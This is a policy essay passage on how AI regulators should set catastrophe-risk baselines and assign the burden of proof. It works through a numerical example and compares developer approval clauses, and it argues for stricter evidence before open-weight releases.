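The carbon market has moved towards outside baselines. In 2023 Verra, a large registry of carbon credits, introduced a method that gives forest projects a baseline derived from regional data instead of letting them write their own. Verra still has a financial interest, since it charges a fee for each credit it issues. A government that wants its own companies to win an AI race would have a similar reason to publish a baseline that makes their systems look safe.

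### The burden of proof

Part of any baseline will remain uncertain, so a regulator has to decide who loses when the evidence can't settle the question. Suppose everyone agrees that catastrophe risk is 4.0% with a new system, and the developer says it would be 3.8% without it. Outsiders accept 3.2 points of that 3.8, from sources such as natural pandemics and open models already in circulation. The other 0.6 points come from systems that the developer expects its rivals to release.

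If the developer has to prove its case, only the 3.2 points count, so the added risk is 0.8 points and the system fails the 0.25-point limit used in earlier examples. If critics have to disprove the developer's forecast, the 3.8% is accepted, so the added risk is 0.2 points and the system passes.

OpenAI's clause on competitors requires OpenAI to "rigorously confirm" what another developer has done, and Anthropic requires additional approval when marginal risk plays a major role. But OpenAI decides whether its confirmation is rigorous enough, and Anthropic's own governing bodies decide whether its case is good enough. An outside regulator would be a better judge of both.

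Putting the burden of proof on developers has drawbacks. If the developer in the example is right, refusing its system means losing all of the system's benefits to avoid only 0.2 points of risk. Small companies may also be unable to pay for the necessary evidence, even when their systems are harmless.

Requiring evidence for a baseline is easier to justify when a mistake is irreversible. A regulator could approve a closed system for six months based on the developer's forecast that rival systems will appear, and withdraw the approval if they don't. It can't withdraw open weights, so a developer that wants to publish them should have to support its baseline with evidence before the release.
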